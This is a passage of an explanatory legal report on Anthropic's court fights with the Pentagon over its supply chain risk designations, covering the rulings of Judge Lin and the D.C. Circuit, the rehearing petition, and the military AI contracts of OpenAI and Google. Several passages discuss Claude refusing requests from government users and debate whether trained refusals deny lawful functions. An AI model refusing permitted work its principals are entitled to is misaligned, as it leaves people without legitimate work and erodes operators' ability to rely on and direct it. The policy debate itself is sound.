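2. Vacatur, which cancels a government action. Lin vacated the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, and steps that agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order.
3. A permanent injunction against carrying out or enforcing the measures.

The March order temporarily suspended the designation without canceling it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California restrained the agencies "pending final resolution of this action." After August, the designation no longer existed, though a higher court could restore it or Hegseth could make a new one.

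Lin sent the matter back to the Pentagon, so he was free to try. At the hearing, Harlow had asked her to send it back but leave the designation in force, and predicted that the Pentagon would correct any defects and reach the same decision. Mongan saw no lawful way for it to do so. Courts sometimes leave a flawed decision in place if canceling it would cause serious disruption or if the flaws are only procedural. Lin found that the designation's flaws were not only procedural, and that the government had identified no harm from her March order in the five months it had been in effect.

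The government argued that Lin should not issue an injunction in addition to vacating Hegseth's actions, because the Supreme Court has suggested that judges should not add an injunction when vacatur is enough. Lin explained that vacatur would not affect Trump's order, and that without an injunction agencies could start obeying it again. The government also argued that Anthropic was speaking freely, had become more valuable and still had federal contracts. Lin credited this to her March order and noted that the government still would not agree to give up the measures.

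As in March, agencies could lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic. Harlow had told Lin that the Pentagon expected to finish removing the company's products by 30 September, and the ruling did not prevent this. The injunction also did not cover the Federal Housing Finance Agency's work as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies it controls.

In March, Lin gave the government seven days to seek an emergency stay, but it did not seek one in that time. It asked for another seven days in August, and she refused.

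### Did the government appeal?

The government had 60 days, until 26 October, to appeal the final judgment issued in August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists only the government's April appeal against the preliminary injunction, but its case summary is dated 19 October, a week before the deadline.

The April appeal was on hold until the Washington case ended, which was still going on in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear that case. No appeals court had reviewed Lin's August judgment by then.

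## Why did the Washington appeals court rule for the Pentagon?

On 25 September 2026, four weeks after Lin's final judgment, the D.C. Circuit upheld Hegseth's other designation of Anthropic, made under Section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Katsas read Section 4713 as covering any supplier that shapes a product in ways that might keep it from working when the military needs it, whatever the supplier's motive. He did not call Anthropic a saboteur or question its good intentions, but the company openly trains Claude to refuse some requests and had rejected the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term. Henderson thought the law covered only deceptive, subversive acts and that Anthropic had committed none.

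### The argument in May

The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation, and they heard the full case on 19 May. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President George H.W. Bush appointed Henderson. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen individuals or groups that filed briefs for Anthropic, including the American Civil Liberties Union, a group of Catholic theologians, 149 former judges and Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary. It lists one supporter of the government, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank.

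In April the judges had told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. The law firm Jones Walker noted that Lin had treated the same question as decisive in March, when she accepted the company's evidence that it could not reach an installed copy of Claude. The judges' remarks in May suggested that this evidence would count for less in Washington. Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called it "a fundamental black box." They worried that nobody can fully predict how a model will behave, even if Anthropic never touches the installed copy.

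Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness."

The judges also asked whether they had the authority to review the designation, and how a court could issue a fixed ruling about a technology that changes so quickly, as Wang noted in *Anthropic v. Hegseth and DOD at the D.C. Circuit* (2026). Reporters disagreed about the likely outcome. Bloomberg thought the court was skeptical of Anthropic, while Courthouse News, in *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach*, expected the judges to find that the Pentagon had exceeded its powers.

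### "What Anthropic does, not why"

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation so as to, for example, "deny" its function. Katsas reads this to mean that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to behave in certain ways, and that it denies the Pentagon one of the model's functions if the training makes Claude refuse a task.

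Katsas saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions." But he held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Suppose a drone maker programs its drones not to take off near airports, to prevent collisions, and tells every buyer about the limit. An army defending an airport still couldn't use the drones there. On Katsas's reading, the law lets the army treat that limit as a supply chain risk.

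The statute's wording gives this reading some support because it is broader than Section 3252's. Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that it did not mean to require a bad motive for the others.

The problem with this reading is its breadth. Every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and makers of ordinary software constantly decide what their customers can't do. If all of them "manipulate" their products, the definition covers nearly everyone, and only the statute's other requirements limit what officials can do. Officials must still find that the risk is significant, that national security requires the exclusion, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

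### Why the majority thought the Pentagon had a reason to worry

Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk in Pentagon information systems, whether the department or its contractors had put it there. He cited Anthropic's description of how it trains the model, past refusals and a dispute over a military operation.

Anthropic had told the court that it builds safety limits into Claude. It has blocked the model from helping anyone make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on its constitution. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said this makes Claude follow "a set of normative principles," including respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei has written that the training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality."

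Anthropic offers such descriptions as evidence that Claude is safe, but a military buyer could conclude from them that a model trained to respect privacy might refuse a lawful intelligence task without anyone at Anthropic intervening or knowing about it. Michael had made a similar point in March when he worried about Claude's "policy bias." That argument did little to help the government under a law about sabotage, because a known tendency to refuse is a defect rather than sabotage, but it is much stronger under a law that ignores motive.

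Katsas also wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. The government's main example in San Francisco was Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Under Katsas's reading, it doesn't help Anthropic that nobody there suspected malice, though it still helps that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and not Claude Gov.

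The third piece of evidence was an Anthropic executive's question about a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic gave the court press reports linking the question to the Maduro raid of 3 January. Michael had written that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working." Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Katsas described it as a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use, and thought it had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

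Anthropic answered that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch.'" Katsas replied that the company could still change Claude's behavior through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." This is a good answer because AI models improve quickly. The Pentagon could keep a version it had already tested and refuse every update, but it would soon be using an outdated model while its enemies used something better. To keep up, it has to accept new versions whose limits Anthropic has chosen. It can test them first, but testers may not think of every situation in which a model will refuse.

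The argument is less convincing about the two restrictions that started the dispute. They were contract terms, and breaking one would not have made Claude stop working. Katsas used the dispute over the operation to connect the restrictions to that risk. It is reasonable to suspect that a company that feels strongly about a limit might one day train it into the model, but this is a prediction about Anthropic's future conduct, and the main evidence for it is a question one executive asked about one operation.

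### A clean break

Like Section 3252, Section 4713 allows exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, pointed out in May that the Pentagon had used a rarely invoked statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

Katsas accepted the Pentagon's reason for going further. Once Hegseth had identified the risk, he could choose "a clean break" over the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by each of the department's main contractors. The Pentagon could end its own agreement with Anthropic, so this argument mainly concerns software inside other companies' products and code, where the Pentagon may not know about it.

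The designation spared the Pentagon from deciding which uses of Claude were dangerous, but it shifted much of the work of finding Claude to contractors. By July, contractors were receiving inconsistent demands to search their systems for Claude and certify that they had removed it.

Using speed and cost as the test is also a problem because a total ban is almost always quicker than tailored measures, so officials could nearly always say that the tailored measures were not reasonably available. Katsas had already read the definition of a supply chain risk very broadly. Reading this requirement loosely as well leaves a supplier few ways to argue that an exclusion went too far.

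### Was notice after the decision good enough?

Hegseth had skipped Section 4713's usual advance notice by declaring the matter urgent, and Anthropic argued that it was not.

The majority decided that any procedural mistake had not harmed Anthropic. On 19 March the Pentagon sent the company a supplemental notice with its supporting documents. Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to change his decision. Katsas wrote that because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge," it "can no longer show prejudice" from not having had an earlier chance to respond.

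This differs from the D.C. Circuit's August ruling for Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker, in which Judge Garcia refused to assume that a reply would have been useless. Katsas did not have to make that assumption, because Hegseth had received Anthropic's reply and rejected it.

But a reply can have more effect before a decision than after it. By June, Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, defended it in two courts and lost in one of them, so changing his mind would have been an embarrassing concession in a lawsuit. If a later hearing always makes up for the lack of an earlier one, an agency risks very little by skipping notice, as long as it eventually reads and rejects the company's objections.

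On the constitutional claim, Katsas held that the need to move quickly let the Pentagon hear Anthropic's side after excluding it. He thought the department had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision. Unlike his answer on the statute, this holding depends on an actual reason for haste. Katsas also noted that the Pentagon had given itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. That can be consistent with urgency, since an agency may want to stop new purchases at once and remove existing software gradually. It is harder to see why the Pentagon couldn't have sent the documents on 3 March and asked for a quick reply while it stopped buying.

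### Speech or a contract term?

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who specializes in free speech, reproduced the majority's main passage on the First Amendment in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Katsas agreed that the Constitution "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that exclusion was a serious enough penalty to count as retaliation, but he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion.

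His argument rested mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and described safety as "the core of Anthropic's mission," yet the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon included Anthropic in a $200 million agreement, and it tried to expand the relationship. It kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 that called for safeguards on AI weapons in democracies. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic finally refused its contract term.

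Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, writing that such rhetoric is seldom a good guide to whether the executive branch has acted lawfully. In any case, he thought the post was mostly about the contract, and he concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual." Hegseth had called Anthropic's behavior a lesson in how not to do business with the Pentagon, demanded access to its models for every lawful purpose, and complained that the company wanted a veto over military operations.

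The timeline is persuasive evidence that officials did not punish Anthropic for its general views on AI, but much weaker evidence that they did not punish it for publicly criticizing the Pentagon during the last days of the talks. That criticism was the speech that mattered most to Lin. Katsas treated Amodei's statement of 26 February as a "final, public refusal" of the term, but it was also an argument about what the government should not do with AI. In the passage Volokh reproduced, Katsas did not mention Michael's complaint that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, although Michael had listed it among his reasons for thinking the company dangerous.

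### Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not reach the First Amendment claim. She gave "manipulate" a narrower meaning because it is the general verb at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and she concluded that it should cover the same kind of conduct. Under her reading, a supplier manipulates a product only if it intends to subvert the product and deceive the buyer.

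Anthropic told the Pentagon in advance what it would not allow and defended those limits in writing for months. Henderson wrote that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

The text also supports her position. The second item on the list doesn't cover a supplier who adds an unwanted function to a product in good faith, because Congress required malice there. If "otherwise manipulate", two items later, includes well-meant design choices, the law covers that supplier anyway, and the word "maliciously" has almost no effect. Judges usually try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

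If "manipulate" requires something like sabotage, as she reads it, she has to explain what the word adds. One answer is that it covers a supplier secretly removing or weakening a function, which is not quite the same as adding one. The phrase "any person" is less of a problem for her than it first appears, because it only means the saboteur can be anyone, including an American, and doesn't define sabotage.

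Henderson also warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." Katsas would presumably answer that officials still need evidence of a significant risk. But if a supplier's refusal of a contract term can provide most of that evidence, Henderson's warning fairly describes how the next negotiation might go.

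### Where the two courts differ

Lin and Katsas both relied on Michael's memorandum and the history of the negotiations, and they reached opposite results on nearly every point.

| | Lin, on Section 3252 and the two posts | Katsas, on Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a supplier a risk | Covert, hostile conduct | Any manipulation that might deny a function |
| Anthropic's restrictions | An open bargaining position | A reason to doubt that Claude would perform |
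| Milder measures | No sign that anyone considered them | Too slow and uncertain |
| Need for haste | None | Enough to justify a hearing afterwards |
| Cause of the exclusion | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Measures under review | A ban across the government, a ban on private business, and one designation | One designation covering Pentagon work |

The two courts disagreed about what makes a supplier a risk because they applied different laws. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252's narrower definition. He held only that they did not control a case under a broader law that Congress had assigned exclusively to his court. The difference matters because an openly announced limit can stop a tool from working even if it falls well short of sabotage.

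The wording also largely explains how each judge treated the restrictions. Lin wanted to know why officials expected sabotage from Anthropic in particular, since any AI company could hide something in an update. Katsas needed only a reason to think that Claude might not do what the Pentagon asked. Anthropic had given him one by refusing a term that, according to Michael, its main rivals had accepted.

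The two courts reviewed overlapping but not identical records. Lin reviewed what officials had decided in February and March, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's file "slim." The Washington case also included a second petition, which Anthropic filed after Hegseth refused in June to withdraw the designation. That petition may have given Katsas more material to consider, but it cannot fully explain why the rulings differed, because both courts took most of the Pentagon's reasons from Michael's four pages.

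Differences between the two statutes explain very little of the judges' disagreement about milder measures. Both laws use nearly the same test, and Hegseth signed both designations on the same day. Lin looked for evidence that an official had compared the options and found none. Katsas asked whether a complete exclusion was a reasonable response to the risk. Lin's approach follows the usual rule more closely, because courts normally judge an agency by the reasons its officials gave. The answer might be different if Hegseth gave a fuller explanation in June.

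The judges also disagreed about whether the Pentagon needed to act so quickly. Section 4713 has an exception for urgent cases that Section 3252 lacks, but the constitutional right to a hearing is the same in both courts. Lin found no emergency because the Pentagon planned a six-month phase-out, while Katsas thought the military needed to act before it heard from Anthropic. Neither law specifies how a judge should weigh such a phase-out against an official's statement that the matter could not wait.

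Both judges relied on the Pentagon's past purchases of Claude, but they reached opposite conclusions about speech. Lin observed that the department had bought Claude with the same restrictions for about a year, so the restrictions could not be what angered officials. Katsas ruled out the company's opinions as the reason, because the department had been buying from the same outspoken company for even longer. Both observations are true, but each undermines the conclusion drawn from the other, since the Pentagon had tolerated both the restrictions and the advocacy until early 2026. The situation changed when Hegseth demanded new terms, Anthropic refused them, and the dispute became public.

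Lin and Katsas also asked different legal questions. After finding that speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. Katsas said that Anthropic had to prove its speech caused the exclusion. He found no connection between the two, so he did not have to consider what the Pentagon would have done if the company had refused without speaking publicly.

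Some of the difference comes from what each court could review. Lin reviewed a ban that reached the National Endowment for the Arts and another that reached contractors' customer service chatbots, and bans that broad easily raise the suspicion of punishment. Katsas reviewed an exclusion from military work, which looks much more like a customer choosing its suppliers. But judges can treat an official's other acts as evidence of his motive, and Katsas could have considered this under Section 4713. Hegseth ordered the designation in the same post as his ban on contractors' private business with Anthropic, which the government later admitted had no legal effect.

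Judicial deference probably explains much of the rest. Katsas concluded that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the defense secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Lin agreed that officials know more than judges about military needs, but she thought she could tell when their response did not match the danger they described. That method worked best on the civilian ban, which was not before Katsas. His caution makes most sense on how reliable a weapon's software has to be, and less on whether a press campaign annoyed officials, since judges have long experience inferring motives from documents.

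### What lawyers and industry made of the ruling

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) was one of the four trade groups that had jointly supported Anthropic in both courts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the result troubling because more kinds of conduct now count as a supply chain risk and contractors face more uncertainty. The wider range of conduct follows directly from Katsas's reading of "manipulate." The added uncertainty depends on how often agencies use the power, and to Anthropic's knowledge, no agency had used Section 4713 before this case.

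Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that companies may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon, even though the court agreed that the Constitution protects such speech. A contractor that refuses a term and publicly explains why now has to persuade a court that officials acted because of the explanation. If officials can point to the refusal instead, the contractor may well lose, so keeping quiet is safer.

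Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling does not require this, because the designation still lets contractors use Claude in work unconnected to the Pentagon. But for a company that does both kinds of work, a complete ban may be easier to enforce than a rule about which programmes can use which tool.

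Eastman (2026) defended the majority in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on the conservative law blog Legal Insurrection. She wrote that the court had confirmed Hegseth's central point, that the Pentagon does not have to rely on an AI supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That is true, but Lin had said the same. The dispute was over whether the Pentagon could also keep Claude out of its contractors' work for the military, and Hegseth's real victory was the majority's ruling that it could.

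Thayer had made a more careful case in August, when he responded to Lin's final ruling. He agreed with her that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security," and that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he said in a statement from AFPI, his think tank, that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations." His argument explains better than Hegseth's posts did why dependence might turn a contract dispute into a security problem. A supplier whose model is built into several military systems has far more power over the military than one that is easy to replace, even if it never intends to use that power. But this doesn't show that Congress wrote Section 4713 to deal with that kind of power.

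### The petition for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. A rehearing by the full court, called "en banc," requires the votes of a majority of its active judges. Courts reserve it for decisions that conflict with earlier rulings or raise "questions of exceptional importance," and Anthropic said this decision did both.

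According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also warned that American businesses could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

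Anthropic claimed a conflict with rulings of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit, and with Lin's decision. The conflict with Lin's decision is the least useful to Anthropic because the federal rules on rehearing address conflicts between appellate decisions, and Katsas had explained that the two cases involved different statutes. The argument about unchecked power, that any agency head could apply the same reading to any technology supplier, is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's view of Anthropic.

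Kevin Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its reading of the statute. Frazier argues that the legislative history gives a different picture of the threats Congress had in mind. He acknowledges that hearings, committee reports and floor statements don't settle what a statute means, and that some observers had predicted courts would stop using them. But he notes that Supreme Court justices from different schools of interpretation have recently been willing to look beyond the text.

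The law's history does favor Anthropic. Congress passed it after scares about foreign spying through Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE, not about a supplier's published terms. A judge who sticks to the text can reply that Congress often writes laws broader than the problem that prompted them, and that "any person" is very broad. Such a judge would likely give more weight to Henderson's argument from the surrounding verbs, because it comes from the statute itself.

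The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation. Under the federal rules, the winning side can respond to a petition for rehearing only if the court asks it to, and courts ordinarily ask before granting one. Such a request would therefore suggest that the court is interested in rehearing the case, but would not guarantee that it will.

Samuel Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), published in Lawfare on 20 November, treats the petition as undecided. Morse thought the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive branch. These cases show that the court is willing to overrule its own panels in disputes about presidential power. They are weaker evidence of what it will do here, because appeals courts reject the great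 majority of such petitions and three successes don't show how many similar requests failed. Henderson's dissent helps Anthropic's chances because it gives the other judges an argument for ruling for Anthropic without deciding the First Amendment question.

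## Who should set the limits on military use of AI?

Judge Lin said it was not her role to decide how freely the military should be able to use AI, the policy question behind the lawsuit. Katsas thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the defense secretary's job. A contract can still set limits, but it binds only one supplier and the government and may stay secret. Congress can pass limits that bind every agency and supplier. The president and the defense secretary can also write rules for the armed forces and later change them.

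The main rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban lethal autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition.

### The case for leaving it to the government

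Michael argued in February that a company should not add its own rules to those Congress has passed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, rests on the same idea. It describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the troops. If an operation goes badly, voters can replace the president, Congress can question the defense secretary, and a commander can lose his post. The public has no comparable power over the head of an AI company. In AFPI's response to Lin's August ruling, Joel Thayer said that the terms of war belong with "those most accountable to the American people" and not with "profit-seeking corporations."

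AFPI told the D.C. Circuit that a supplier able to withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how this can happen. A supplier can write refusals into the model or its terms of service, and an update can change which requests the model will handle. Once the military has built its work around one model, the possibility of withdrawal is enough to give the supplier bargaining power. Officers may be unable to find out why the model refused a request, and over time they may stop asking for things it won't do.

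Commanders also need to know in advance what a tool will do. An officer whose base is under attack can't stop to work out whether an automatic defense counts as "lethal autonomous warfare."

The Pentagon adds that the law already covers the dangers. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act restricts spying inside the United States, and the Posse Comitatus Act limits the military's role in domestic law enforcement. On this view, Anthropic's two restrictions either repeated the law or set stricter limits that no legislature had approved.

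### The case for letting suppliers set limits

Anthropic's first argument for setting limits, which Amodei made to the Pentagon in January, is that it knows where Claude is unreliable. A crane maker can set a maximum load without trying to run the building site. The developer's warning is valuable evidence even for a customer that does its own testing, but this supports listening to the developer more than it supports letting it make the final decision.

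The surveillance restriction depends more on gaps in the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 6 July that the Pentagon regularly acquires huge commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data, and that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. Senator Elissa Slotkin told a recent hearing, "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law," and blamed both parties in Congress, according to Newswav.

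These gaps weaken Michael's appeal to democracy. Congress has not forbidden the Pentagon from using AI to analyze purchased records of the whole population, but the lack of a ban doesn't mean that Congress debated the practice and approved it.

Even so, this does not mean Anthropic should fill the gaps. Knowing how a model fails gives a company no special insight into how much privacy citizens should have. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company had. But he thinks that the use of AI to pick bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO," and that only public institutions can settle the question.

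Abiri, a law professor, also points out that Anthropic's published constitution for Claude does not fully cover its specialized models. The company told *TIME* that military versions "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution." The public can therefore read the values Anthropic wants for the civilian Claude but can't tell how far they apply to military versions. For the same reason, the constitution is weaker evidence for Katsas's worry that Claude might refuse military tasks.

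In 2023, Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about a thousand Americans proposed principles for an AI model. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's by only about half. This shows that a thoughtful company's principles can differ a good deal from those of the public it hopes to protect, though the experiment was not about war.

The simplest argument for Anthropic is that a supplier may turn down work it considers unsafe. Thayer accepts this, and the Pentagon seems to as well. Google left a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported, and still got a classified AI contract in April. But Google declined a whole project, while Anthropic wanted to sell Claude for most military work and exclude two uses. Thayer objects to a company selling its product to the military and also restricting its use once the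 military depends on it.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI published part of its contract the day after Trump's ban. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use its models "for all lawful purposes." The company still says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

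The contract's wording on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control," so it doesn't prohibit this use when no such requirement exists.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so its protections would survive if the government loosened them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) addressed that claim within days. The contract's published text only partly supports it. The testing requirement cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but the text gives no date for the policies that require human control. The missing date could matter because Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

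The surveillance terms became stricter on 2 March. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new version prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had warned about. The Pentagon agreed to this wording while it was still arguing with Anthropic over a clause on bulk data. But the terms cover only "deliberate" or "intentional" surveillance, and Warren asked Hegseth whether the new contracts allow incidental surveillance. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

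OpenAI also kept technical control of its models, which run only in the cloud, behind safety software that the company operates and updates. Its security-cleared engineers work alongside the government. OpenAI argues that keeping the models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the weapon itself. That holds for a drone that has lost its connection, but a connected one could in principle take instructions from a model in a data center, so the contract's wording still matters.

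Google's contract is known only through press reports. It permits "any lawful government purpose," according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. It also says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. In a contract, "should not" is usually weaker than "may not."

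Google must also help adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that his employer was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions," according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson said the company still believed that AI should not do either thing without appropriate human oversight.

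Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, reached its own agreement on classified systems in February. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's, but xAI's contract is not public. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with all of these companies and others. AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* lists seven, and Warren's letter adds Oracle as an eighth. One of the seven, the startup Reflection, had not yet publicly released a model.

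Warren wrote that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use." She asked for the full text by 20 July, and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. The answer would show whether Anthropic turned down a deal like OpenAI's or was never offered one. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same agreement.

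### Is a contract limit a veto?

The Pentagon signed with OpenAI and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, even though OpenAI came closer to having a veto, if that means the power to stop an operation in progress. Anthropic could not see or block what the Pentagon did with its installed copies of Claude. OpenAI runs the software that filters requests and says it can independently check that nobody crosses its red lines.

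The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon cared more about who writes the rules than about who controls the software. OpenAI's weapons clause mostly repeats the government's own policies, so officials could sign it without admitting that a company had told them what to do. Anthropic's restrictions would have applied even to uses the law allowed. The surveillance wording of 2 March does not fit this explanation perfectly, because it seems to restrict legal purchases of data. The Pentagon can apparently accept an extra limit if it sees the limit as stating what it already intends to do.

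The Pentagon is right that a promise matters even if no one can enforce it. A military that keeps its promises will follow a contract even when nobody is monitoring it, so a restriction can change what a commander does. But a fixed rule differs from a veto because planners know about it in advance and can choose another tool for the excluded task. Anthropic's suggestion that it might waive the restrictions in particular cases was closer to a veto.

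Anthropic had offered to state in writing that it had no right to veto lawful military decisions, and Google's contract contains almost the same disclaimer. Anthropic and the Pentagon could therefore agree that a company should not control military operations, but still disagree about whether it may sell a product while permanently excluding two uses.

Wei and Shu propose lowering the stakes by having the military treat models as interchangeable parts of a government-owned system with its own rules, records and final human approval. No supplier's policy could then hold up a mission for long. Their proposal is conceptual and untested, but the Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude, so its models were probably far from interchangeable.

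Interchangeable models would also make company limits much less useful to the public. If one supplier refused to help with surveillance, the Pentagon could give the task to another. A company's restriction protects people only if every capable supplier insists on it, or if the military cannot easily replace the one that does, a dependence the Pentagon fears.

### The government's new rules

Trump's June memorandum requires national security agencies to make sure no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their people depend on. A company also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that show a repeated pattern of violating the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

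The memorandum does not mention Anthropic or make clear how it would apply to the company's restrictions. Claude on a classified network arguably met the technical standard already, because Anthropic could not access it there. OpenAI's cloud service might have more trouble meeting it, unless the government's agreement to OpenAI's safety software counts as approval. An agency could also read "prevent use" to include contract terms, and a supplier that kept insisting on such a term might then lose government work.

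*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* presents separate assessments by two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, who worked at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum settles who controls an installed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do. He wants Congress to decide. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than Trump's language suggests. He supports making commanders accountable but doubts that people will trust this White House to respect the checks that accountability requires. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is harsher and says the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties.

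For civilian purchases, the GSA moved toward the Pentagon's position and then retreated. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from March, would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose." It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies," though suppliers would not have had to retrain their models. The clause would have overridden a usage policy like Anthropic's but could have left in place refusals that came from training.

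The GSA dropped both provisions in June after industry objected, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The revised license covered only the work described in each contract and the features the company sells commercially.

The final clause took effect on 19 October as a temporary departure from the agency's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists what changed after June and does not include the "any lawful" license among the additions. The clause does override conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Civilian buyers also treat the loss of a model's safety guardrails as a concern, since the clause requires contractors to tell the government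 within seven days about a change that materially weakens them.

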